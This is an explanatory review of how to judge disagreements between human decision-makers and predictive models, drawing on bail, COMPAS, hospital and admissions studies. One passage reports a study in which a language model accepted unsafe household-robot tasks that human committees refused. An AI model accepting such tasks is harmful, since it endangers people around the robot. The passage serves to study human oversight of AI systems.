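# When human judgement and a model's prediction disagree: finding out which one is wrong and deciding which to follow

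## Two decision-makers and the ways each can be wrong

Many decisions about individual people rest on a forecast. A doctor who sends a patient home from an emergency department expects no heart attack in the coming weeks, and a judge who releases a defendant before trial expects that person to come back to court. Researchers have built statistical tools to make such forecasts for about a century, and hospitals and courts now often show the tool's prediction to the person deciding. A *model* here means any such tool, from a points score a clerk adds up on paper to an image classifier or a language model. The *outcome* is what turns out to be true of the case. An *override* is a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

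People and models often disagree. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, one of them must be wrong, and usually nobody can tell at the time which one. Past cases can help, but only if someone first works out what kind of disagreement it is and what counts as being right.

### Predictions and decisions

A prediction is a claim about the world: this patient has a 10% chance of a heart attack. A decision is an act: order the test, or don't. Between them stands a threshold, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, and its level depends on what the possible mistakes cost. A *false positive* is a predicted event that does not happen; a *false negative* is an event that happens although the prediction was "no". If the event has probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative, while acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false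 positive. Acting is the cheaper course once p exceeds

cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Suppose a doctor thinks a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as a needless test. The threshold for testing is then 1/20, or 5%, and the patient with a 10% risk gets the test. Under a hospital protocol that uses a ratio of 4 to 1, the threshold is 20%, and the same patient goes home. The risk estimate is 10% in both cases, so more data on heart attacks won't settle the dispute, which is about how much worse one error is than the other. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) also treat the choice of threshold as a normative question. They add that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution, which a risk score does not cover, so a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may still have predicted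 the risk correctly.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is misleading when the event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Accuracy also requires a threshold, because a probability of 35% can't be called right or wrong until somebody decides whether it counts as a yes.

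The AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. Even at 0.73, a tool ranks more than a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round.

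A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes all the stated risks too low. If a model gives everyone the population's average rate, its calibration is perfect but its AUC is 0.5. Anyone who applies a 5% threshold depends heavily on calibration, but very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report it.

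People are harder to score in this way because most of them answer yes or no and never state a probability. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, used data from an earlier experiment in which 20 online workers had predicted whether each of 1,000 defendants would reoffend within two years. The researchers turned the number of yes answers into a ten-point score and compared it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. With a cut-off of 5 on both scales, the human score was 66% accurate and COMPAS 65%, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.70. COMPAS missed more of the defendants who did reoffend, correctly identifying 62% of them compared with 68% for the human score. The human score raised more false alarms, as it was right about 64% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 69% for COMPAS.

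### Where the errors come from

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the two judgements as functions with different inputs. The model's prediction depends on recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The human's judgement depends on those same facts, on unrecorded facts, and on noise. The unrecorded facts are the human's *private information*, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. Noise is everything that sways a judgement but does little to predict the outcome, such as the judge's tiredness.

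Noise makes people judge the same case differently. In the data that Tan and colleagues used, about 80% of the workers who assessed a given defendant agreed with one another, and the rest reached the opposite answer from the same description. Bias pushes judgements in a consistent direction, so averaging over more people does not remove it. Workers who knew the defendants' race rated Black defendants higher and white defendants lower than workers who did not know it, by about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale. That shift is small, and some of it may come from differences between the two groups of workers.

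People can also hold too simple a view of risk. The workers' scores followed the number of prior offences most closely, and then age. COMPAS scores relied on the same two facts. Tan and colleagues found that people and the model tended to make the same mistakes when prior offences and age were not enough to tell who would reoffend, so their agreement in those cases was not evidence that they were right.

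A model's most obvious weakness is that it can't use information nobody recorded, such as a tattoo. A less visible weakness is a flawed label, the quantity that developers train the model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial program that selected patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients because access to care is unequal, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet by some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like a good stand-in for health. An auditor who used costs as the outcome would have thought a doctor mistaken for overriding the program to help a very sick patient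 with low bills.

A model can also be wrong because conditions have changed since its data were collected. If a court starts sending defendants text reminders and more of them turn up, a model fitted to the previous ten years of missed court dates will keep predicting the old rate of absence until somebody refits it. Skewed data are another source of error. When most of the records come from men, a single formula for everybody mainly describes men, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that treating women like men can overstate women's risk of reoffending.

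### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing human and statistical forecasts well before they had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also made no forecast in a sizeable share of cases, while the count produced one for every case.

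The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" meant an expert's informal judgement, and "statistical" meant a fixed rule based on past frequencies. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study, once later critics had corrected the one that Meehl had scored for the clinicians.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis (a pooling of results across studies), covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In Grove and Meehl's early account of the results, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. A study counted as favouring one method only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no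 field or type of expert in common. In another meta-analysis, from 2006, 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians.

These numbers are hard to dismiss because in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after meeting each student and reading interview notes, personality scores and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Having information the model lacks therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, because someone still has to pick out the part that matters and give it the right weight.

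In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that the rules for comparing human and algorithmic predictions nearly decide the result. Both sides predict one of a few fixed outcomes from machine-readable data, and the one with the better average score wins. Suppose 30% of a group of defendants with identical recorded facts will reoffend. Predicting "no" for all of them is right 70% of the time. A judge who has only those facts, and who says "yes" to 30% of the group on instinct, will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Nobody limited to the recorded facts can expect to beat the best single answer for the group. But the argument doesn't cover a judge with private information, because a fact outside the record can split the group into people who will reoffend and people who won't.

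Meehl gave the standard example of a person knowing something the model doesn't. An actuarial table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but held that their record still has to hold up when their correct and incorrect predictions are counted: "we can check up on him actuarially."

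An invented example shows why the counting matters. Over 100 Fridays the professor goes 90 times, and two of the ten absences are due to a visible broken leg. The table's constant "yes" is right 90 times. An observer who overrides it only for the broken leg is right 92 times. If the observer also overrides it on ten more Fridays because the professor looks tired, and the professor goes on nine of them, the total falls to 84, which is lower than the table's even though the observer knew about the broken leg and the table did not include it.

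### Why average accuracy does not settle a disagreement

The studies since Meehl compare averages over all cases. A doctor looking at a conflicting prediction has a narrower problem, since the conflict itself is evidence that this may not be an average case. Take 100 invented yes-or-no cases with known outcomes:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 | 5 |

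Out of 100 cases, the model is right in 85 and the human in 80. They agree in 75 cases and are right in 70 of those, about 93%. They disagree in the other 25, and the model is right in 15 of those, or 60%. Someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy will therefore trust it far too much when the two disagree, which is when the choice matters. With nothing else to go on, following the model is still the better bet, but overriding it would have been correct in 10 of the 25 disagreements.

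The two averages are also not enough to work out the 60%. They give only the difference between the number of cases that the model alone gets right and the number that the human alone gets right, which is five. If those counts were 5 and 0, the model would be right in every disagreement, but if they were 20 and 15, it would be right in only 57% of them. Telling these situations apart requires comparing both judgements with the outcome in each case, and outcomes are often missing for people whom an earlier decision kept in jail or left untested (the problem of *selective labels*).

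The table also gives two standards for judging the human and model together. *Augmentation* means that the human does better with the model than without it, which here requires a score above 80. *Complementarity*, or synergy, means that the pair does better than either alone, which requires a score above 85. If someone picked the right answer in every disagreement, the pair would reach 95, a limit known as the *oracle ceiling*.

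People assisted by AI commonly do better than people alone (augmentation), but it is less common for the combination to beat both the person and the AI working alone (complementarity). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in a hospital or a court. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, the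 gain over people alone was 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination trailed the better performer by 0.35.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. In one set of experiments that the 2024 analysis describes, an AI system was 73% accurate both at classifying images of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which is augmentation but still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. People can also give advice more weight than its accuracy warrants (*automation bias*) or less (*automation neglect*).

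To get more than 85 answers right in the invented example, someone must be able to tell the 10 good overrides from the 15 bad ones before the outcome is known. Suppose 10 of the 25 disagreements concern patients over 80, and the human is right in eight of those but in only two of the other 15. Following the human for patients over 80 and the model for everyone else then gives 70 + 8 + 13 = 91 correct answers. The older patients form a *disagreement region*, a group that can be described in advance and in which the human and the model tend to disagree.

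## Mapping where the human and the model disagree

In the invented example, the useful group was patients over 80. In real records, nobody knows beforehand which groups will matter, so an analyst has to search past cases for them.

### Recording and sorting the judgements

Each case needs a human judgement, a model prediction and an outcome. The human should answer before seeing the prediction, because people who have seen it tend to repeat the model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in checking AI systems, such as whether a chatbot is deceiving its user. Unaided committees of three people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, got wrong. Committees whose members had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet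 were right on only 20.6% of them. This comparison was observational, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, if a hospital stores only the decision a doctor made after seeing the model's alert, its records will probably miss some disagreements, including cases in which the doctor's first thought was right.

The analyst then sorts the cases by the human's answer, the model's answer and the outcome. If each of these is yes or no, there are eight kinds of case. If the model flags half of the patients and the doctor flags a fifth, many of their disagreements only reflect different thresholds for flagging.

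To find out what the cases of each kind have in common, the analyst fits an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read its whole rule. A common choice is a short decision tree, which groups cases by the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25. The analyst should then check each group on cases that were not used to find it.

### COMPAS and the 1,000 defendants

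Tan and colleagues compared the COMPAS scores with the online workers' predictions this way. They chose a cut-off of 5 because the two scores had roughly equal error rates at that point. The table lists the eight kinds of case, and each percentage covers two rows. The descriptions come from a decision tree and from a clustering method, which groups similar defendants without preset categories.

| COMPAS | Workers | Reoffended? | Who was right | Share of defendants | Typical defendants |
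|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Both | 49.0% (this row and the next) | 2 to 12 prior offences |
| Low | Low | No | Both | | Aged 24 to 48, at most 1 prior offence |
| High | Low | Yes | COMPAS | 16.2% (this row and the next) | Aged 24 to 48, no prior offences |
| Low | High | No | COMPAS | | Over 32, 2 to 5 prior offences |
| Low | High | Yes | Workers | 15.9% (this row and the next) | Similar to those with the same scores who did not reoffend |
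| High | Low | No | Workers | | Similar to those with the same scores who did reoffend |
| High | High | No | Neither | 18.9% (this row and the next) | No clear pattern |
| Low | Low | Yes | Neither | | No clear pattern |

The cases that both sides got right were easy. Defendants whom both correctly rated high had 7.9 prior offences on average, and those whom both correctly rated low had 0.34 and were about ten years older.

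The direction of the disagreements also follows a pattern. Workers gave low scores and COMPAS gave high scores to many defendants with no prior offences. For defendants over 32 with two to five prior offences, the reverse was often true. To see why, Tan and colleagues fitted an additive model to each score, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. This makes it possible to plot how much the predicted score rises with each further prior offence. All the models used the same features, including age, race, sex, prior offences and the current charge. The workers' scores depended more than COMPAS's did on the number of prior offences and on whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. Age had a similar effect on both. A clean record therefore lowered the workers' scores more than COMPAS's, and a few prior offences raised them more.

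The researchers also fitted trees to the difference between the COMPAS score and the workers' score. These trees split on prior offences and age but not on race, even when the workers knew the defendant's race. Such a tree doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it doesn't require outcomes, so an analyst can fit one before finding out whether the human or the model was right.

Knowing where COMPAS and the workers disagreed did not help much in deciding which to believe. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk and the workers rated low, those who reoffended looked much like those who did not. The type of crime separated the two groups to some extent, but some of the trees did not separate them at all.

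### Why the hybrids stayed far below the ceiling

A method that always picked the right side would be correct for 49.0 + 16.2 + 15.9 = 81.1% of defendants. This oracle ceiling is about 16 points above the accuracy of either side alone. Both sides are wrong about the remaining 18.9%, so no method that only chooses between their answers can get those cases right.

Tan and colleagues tried three ways of getting closer to the oracle. The first took a weighted average of the two scores. The second, the direct hybrid, predicted reoffending from both scores together with facts about the defendant and the workers. The third, the indirect hybrid, predicted which score to trust and then used that score. On the 32% of defendants over whom the workers and COMPAS disagreed, the best hybrid had an AUC of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across ten random splits of the data. A model that used the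 workers' score and the defendant's features, but not COMPAS, reached 0.59, the workers' score alone reached 0.56, and COMPAS alone reached 0.49. Across all 1,000 defendants, the best hybrid had an AUC of 0.74, compared with up to 0.73 for picking one of the two scores at random for each defendant and 0.85 for the oracle.

When one side predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the other predicts the opposite, choosing the right side is the same task as predicting whether the defendant will reoffend. The hybrid has to make that prediction for the defendants on whom the two sides disagree. A model that had only these defendants' recorded features reached an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The workers could add little because they had read short descriptions built from the same records and had no private information.

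Noise alone can produce a high oracle ceiling. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide whether a defendant will reoffend. They will both be wrong in a quarter of cases, so their oracle ceiling is 75%, but no rule for choosing between the coins will be right more than half the time. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that a pair of language models judged 56 of 89 pitches for management research correctly, and that a majority of experts was right about 13 of the others. The paper rightly presents the resulting 77.5% as a retrospective bound, not as the accuracy of a usable rule.

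Tan and colleagues offer other explanations for their result. The outcome data miss crimes that never led to an arrest, the workers had no experience of criminal justice, and the sample was small. There were about 320 disagreements, and a fifth of them were held back for testing, so each test used only about 64 defendants and could easily have missed a modest real advantage.

### Disagreements in which one side is usually right

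Studies of language models have found similar ceilings. In the work by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, which puts the ceiling at 78.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was right on 68.9% of questions and the people on 49.9%, but on 8.9% of all questions the people were right and the model was wrong, which puts the ceiling at 77.8%.

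In some of these disagreements, unlike those in the COMPAS data, there is a usable clue about who is right. One set of questions asked about customs in different cultures and let the respondent mark several answers as true. Shi and colleagues found that the committees won 96 disagreements and Sonnet won 23 when Sonnet marked more than one answer, but Sonnet won 133 and the committees won 20 when it marked exactly one. The number of answers Sonnet marks is visible before the correct answer is known, so it could guide the decision about which to follow. However, all but 86 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer, and the committees' advantage when Sonnet marks several might disappear if someone told the model this.

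Another set asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the committees accepted. A rule for choosing between them has to start from their two answers, because whether the task is unsafe isn't yet known. The committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, so when the committee refused and Sonnet accepted, the committee was right in 48 of 63 cases, or 76%. Someone could follow the committee in such cases, provided the pattern holds for new tasks.

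### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

Many courts and hospitals have years of human decisions but no model predictions. They can still build a model of the decision-maker and look for cases in which that person departed from their usual rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to grant a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything up front, and granted one in 17.5% of cases. The models predict the magistrate's ruling, not what the defendant went on to do.

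A single decision tree is a weak basis for calling a ruling unusual, since a slightly different tree might have predicted it. The researchers therefore used a *Rashomon set*, which is all the models of a given type that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Here, that meant every tree of up to five levels that came within 1% of the best tree on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises size. The set held between 7 and 1,188 trees, depending on the magistrate. The study called a case "unexplainable" if every tree in the set predicted a different ruling from the one the magistrate made.

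Such cases made up about 18% of all rulings, ranging from 2% to 33% depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of them and found a reason in every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible kinds of bond ticked. In others the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant was released because he had missed a court date while in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details that the database lacked. For example, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but only one got a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their baby.

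These records show that magistrates have private information and say that they use it. They are weaker evidence that the information caused the unusual rulings, because nobody read a matching sample of the cases that the trees predicted correctly, and those hearings surely had details of their own. The study also didn't use data on later arrests or missed court dates, so we can't tell from it whether the unusual rulings were wise.

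Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplainable cases, those that decision trees could not match, and then fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of those rulings. This overstates how rule-bound the magistrates are, because the hardest rulings to match had already been removed. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the best tree was 66% accurate on all cases and 92% accurate on the remaining ones.

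No two magistrates ruled on the same case, so the study could not observe them disagreeing. It applied each magistrate's trees to another magistrate's cases and recorded where the two sets of trees gave different answers. A program then searched for combinations of up to three facts that made a difference more likely. It scored each rule by its *confidence*, the share of matching cases in which the trees differ, and its *lift*, that share divided by the share for all cases. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 differed 94% of the time, with a lift of 1.67. Dividing 94% by 1.67 gives their rate of difference across all cases, about 56%. The trees for Judges 1 and 17 differed in 420 of the 493 cases where the charge was assault on a family member, the defendant had at most one earlier felony, and the new offence took place under supervision.

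### Algorithms that search for regions

A decision tree splits all the cases at once and may cut through the middle of an interesting group. Other algorithms look for the groups directly. The simplest to follow is subgroup search, which *Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018) applies to disagreements among several classifiers. Its search starts with descriptions that have one condition, such as "under 30". It keeps the 25 that score best, adds a second condition to each, and repeats this up to three conditions. It ignores groups with less than 4% of the cases. An analyst can include a human decision-maker as one more classifier.

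The score can separate steady disagreement from random disagreement. If a doctor and a model disagree steadily, somebody can write down a rule about how they differ. The score uses entropy, a measure that for yes-or-no answers is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The program averages the entropy of the answers within each case, then subtracts the average entropy of each classifier's answers across the group. Suppose four classifiers answer yes, yes, no, yes on each of three cases. The entropy within each case is 0.81, and no classifier changes its answer, so the group scores 0.81. In another group of two cases, the classifiers split evenly on one case and all answer no on the other. Two of them change their answers between the cases, and the score is 0.

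Where each case has had only one decision-maker, as in Harris County, *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (2021) gives a method that doesn't need a separate model of every judge. It runs in a loop:

1. Fit a model of the average decision for a case with given facts, and start with all cases as the region.
2. Within the region, mark the decision-makers who say yes at least as often as that model predicts.
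3. Fit another model to find the kinds of case in which the marked people exceed the prediction by the most.
4. Make those cases the new region, and go back to the second step until the region stops changing.

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. Its method, DiffSub, searches for readable descriptions of groups in which two populations have similar characteristics but unusually different outcomes.

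Images and free text have no ready-made columns such as age or prior offences, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar images or texts close together. In their method, IntegrAI, a region is a neighbourhood around a point in that space, with advice either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm adds one region at a time, choosing the one that would most reduce people's errors compared with how they already use the AI. Disagreement alone would be a poor criterion, because a region can contain plenty of it and still be worthless. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that a rule that calls for human input wherever the human and the AI are predicted to differ most will pick topics on which neither opinion is related to the outcome.

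A language model then describes each IntegrAI region in words, based on 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside. The program finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, then prompts the language model for a better description. In one case, the first description covered highways at night but left out that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After a crowded city street served as a counterexample, the description became "uncongested highway during the night".

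Mozannar and colleagues tested the rules on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs. People alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI alone 79.0%. People working with the AI were right 77.2% of the time, or 82.6% if they had first taken lessons on the regions. The lessons made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was 20 points better than the people. Accuracy there was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Showing the advice next to each item, without the lessons, did not reliably improve accuracy on either task.

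A fluent description can also make a region seem more reliable than it is. The researchers planted artificial regions in the data and measured how well the regions the algorithm found matched them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on the exam questions but only 0.06 on the road photographs, although it still did better than the three other methods they tried. Even an accurate region describes a group, so explaining why a doctor and a model disagree about one patient takes other tools.

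Patterns in small regions need particular suspicion because they can easily be due to chance. In the invented example, the human was right in eight of the ten disagreements over patients aged above 80. Ten tosses of a fair coin give eight or more heads about 5% of the time, so about five in 100 groups of that size would show such a result by luck. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) allows for the number of groups searched when comparing two kinds of model on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. The models' predictions differed repeatably for patients with a cardiac diagnosis. The estimated difference was also high for a narrower group, defined by age as well as a cardiac diagnosis, but it was too uncertain for the group to count as a priority.

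### Would another judge or another model have disagreed?

When a doctor disagrees with a model, another doctor might have agreed with it. The direct way to check is to have a second person judge some of the same cases without seeing the first person's answers. Tan and colleagues had 20 judgements per defendant, so the quirks of individual workers largely averaged out, which doesn't happen with a single judge's rulings.

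In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues had no identical cases to compare, so they matched similar ones on their facts, giving extra weight to important facts such as age and type of offence. The same magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. They describe the 55% as close to random guessing, but chance agreement is well above 50% when one ruling is much more common than the other. Two magistrates who each granted bonds to a random 17.5% of defendants would agree in 0.825² + 0.175² = 71% of cases. Agreement well below that suggests that some magistrates grant bonds much more often than others, though their caseloads also differed somewhat, which may explain part of the gap. If a model disagrees with one of these magistrates, there is a fair chance that another would have agreed with it.

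The model's prediction can be just as accidental. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this in admissions to a selective American university. They built two models with the same method and features to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models' AUCs on later applicants were 0.81 and 0.82. Admissions officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10, showing which tenth of the applicants the person fell into.

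The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and about 41% of all applicants had scores at least two points apart. The models differed most in the middle of the range and least at the extremes. This check requires only refitting the model on slightly different data. A human who departs from a displayed score of 4 may be agreeing with an equally good model that would have shown a 6, so it makes little sense to count that as overriding the prediction, as if there were only one.

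Lee and colleagues also tested whether the choice of model affected applicants' chances of admission. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

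The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but discounted differences of a point or two. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and no applicant advanced or dropped out because of it, so a score with more authority might have had more influence. The data rule out an increase of much more than one percentage point in the chance of admission, but even an increase of that size would matter to applicants. Only about 4% of them got in, so one percentage point would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter.

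## Using outcomes to find out who was right

Looking up what happened can settle a past disagreement, but often the decision itself prevented anyone from observing the outcome. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, and an untested patient has no test result. This problem, called selective labels, can make either the human or the model look better than they are.

### How missing outcomes flatter one side

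Suppose a model rates 100 emergency patients as likely to have a blocked heart artery. Doctors test 40 of them, finding a blockage in 20, and send the other 60 home untested. An analyst who assumes the untested patients have blockages at the same rate as the tested ones will conclude that the doctors missed 30 patients with blockages, while one who treats a missing result as "no blockage" will conclude that they missed none.

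Perhaps the doctors chose whom to test by looking at an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the model never received, and only three of the 60 had a blockage. Assuming that the two groups are alike would then make the model look better than it is, because 27 blockages that did not exist would be counted as misses by the doctors. Or perhaps the doctors chose almost at random, and about 30 of the 60 had a blockage. In that case, treating the missing results as healthy would make the doctors look better than they are. The records look the same in both situations, so collecting ten times as many would not show which one is real.

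Treatment can distort recorded outcomes. If a doctor overrides a low-risk prediction and treats the patient, preventing a heart attack, the record shows a low-risk prediction and no heart attack, so the model seems to have been right.

One common correction is to give some tested patients extra weight. If doctors test a quarter of the patients with a given set of recorded facts, each tested patient counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who weren't tested. This works if chance alone decided which of those patients got the test, so it assumes that the doctors had no useful information beyond the recorded facts. Whether they did is often the point in dispute.

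### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign defendants to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges receive similar cases. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, which makes it possible to observe what such defendants do after release. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this difference between judges to study bail decisions.

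In an invented example, a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 miss court. The analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and counts the 40 the model rates riskiest as jailed. That leaves 50 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If only 5 of them missed court, compared with the strict judge's 10, the model's selection was better.

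The method can test only rules that jail more people than the lenient judge did. The ten defendants that judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the model also benefits from anything the judge noticed about them.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less well supported than the comparison of judges, because the simulated rule releases some people whom real judges jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model, so a randomised trial is needed to find out what judges would do if they saw the model's predictions.

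Analysts can use the same variation between judges to estimate the average risk of a whole group. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among those released gets to the rate for all defendants, so an analyst can extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the assignment of judges in New York City to estimate average risk by race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of release decisions, meaning racial differences in release rates among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

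### Bounds when the answer stays hidden

Sometimes the data can only narrow the range of possible answers. In the invented example, 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed court, and anywhere from none to all of the ten in jail might have missed it if released. So between 18 and 28 would have missed court if everyone had gone free. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same range applies to them. Ten of the 50 the strict judge released missed court, so between 8 and 18 of the 50 in jail, or 16% to 36%, would have missed it if released. Without the lenient judge's results, the range would have been 0% to 100%.

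*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) uses such ranges to test whether a decision-maker makes systematic prediction mistakes. If a judge estimates risk correctly and jails everyone above some threshold, no group of released defendants can have an average risk above the threshold, and no group of jailed defendants can have an average risk below it. This is true even if the judge has private information, because the judge's estimates already include it.

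Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants with long records, and 45% of them missed court. The threshold must be at least 45% to justify those releases, but no higher than 36% to justify jailing the other 50 defendants. No single threshold meets both conditions, so the judge either misjudged someone's risk or applied different thresholds to different defendants.

A judge may have good reason to vary the threshold. For example, a judge who thinks jail does more harm to young people may accept a higher risk before jailing them. The analyst therefore has to decide which facts may legitimately affect the threshold, and compare only defendants who are alike in those respects. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can also reject the finding that a judge made mistakes. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of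 New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The figure is a minimum because some mistakes are too small, or too well hidden by missing outcomes, for the test to detect.

Bounds can also show that a model is bad. Suppose judges released 90 of 100 defendants with the same recorded facts, and nine of those released missed their court date. Even if all ten jailed defendants would have missed theirs, the total would be only 19 of 100. A model that predicts a missed date for everyone in this group is therefore less accurate than one that predicts everyone will appear.

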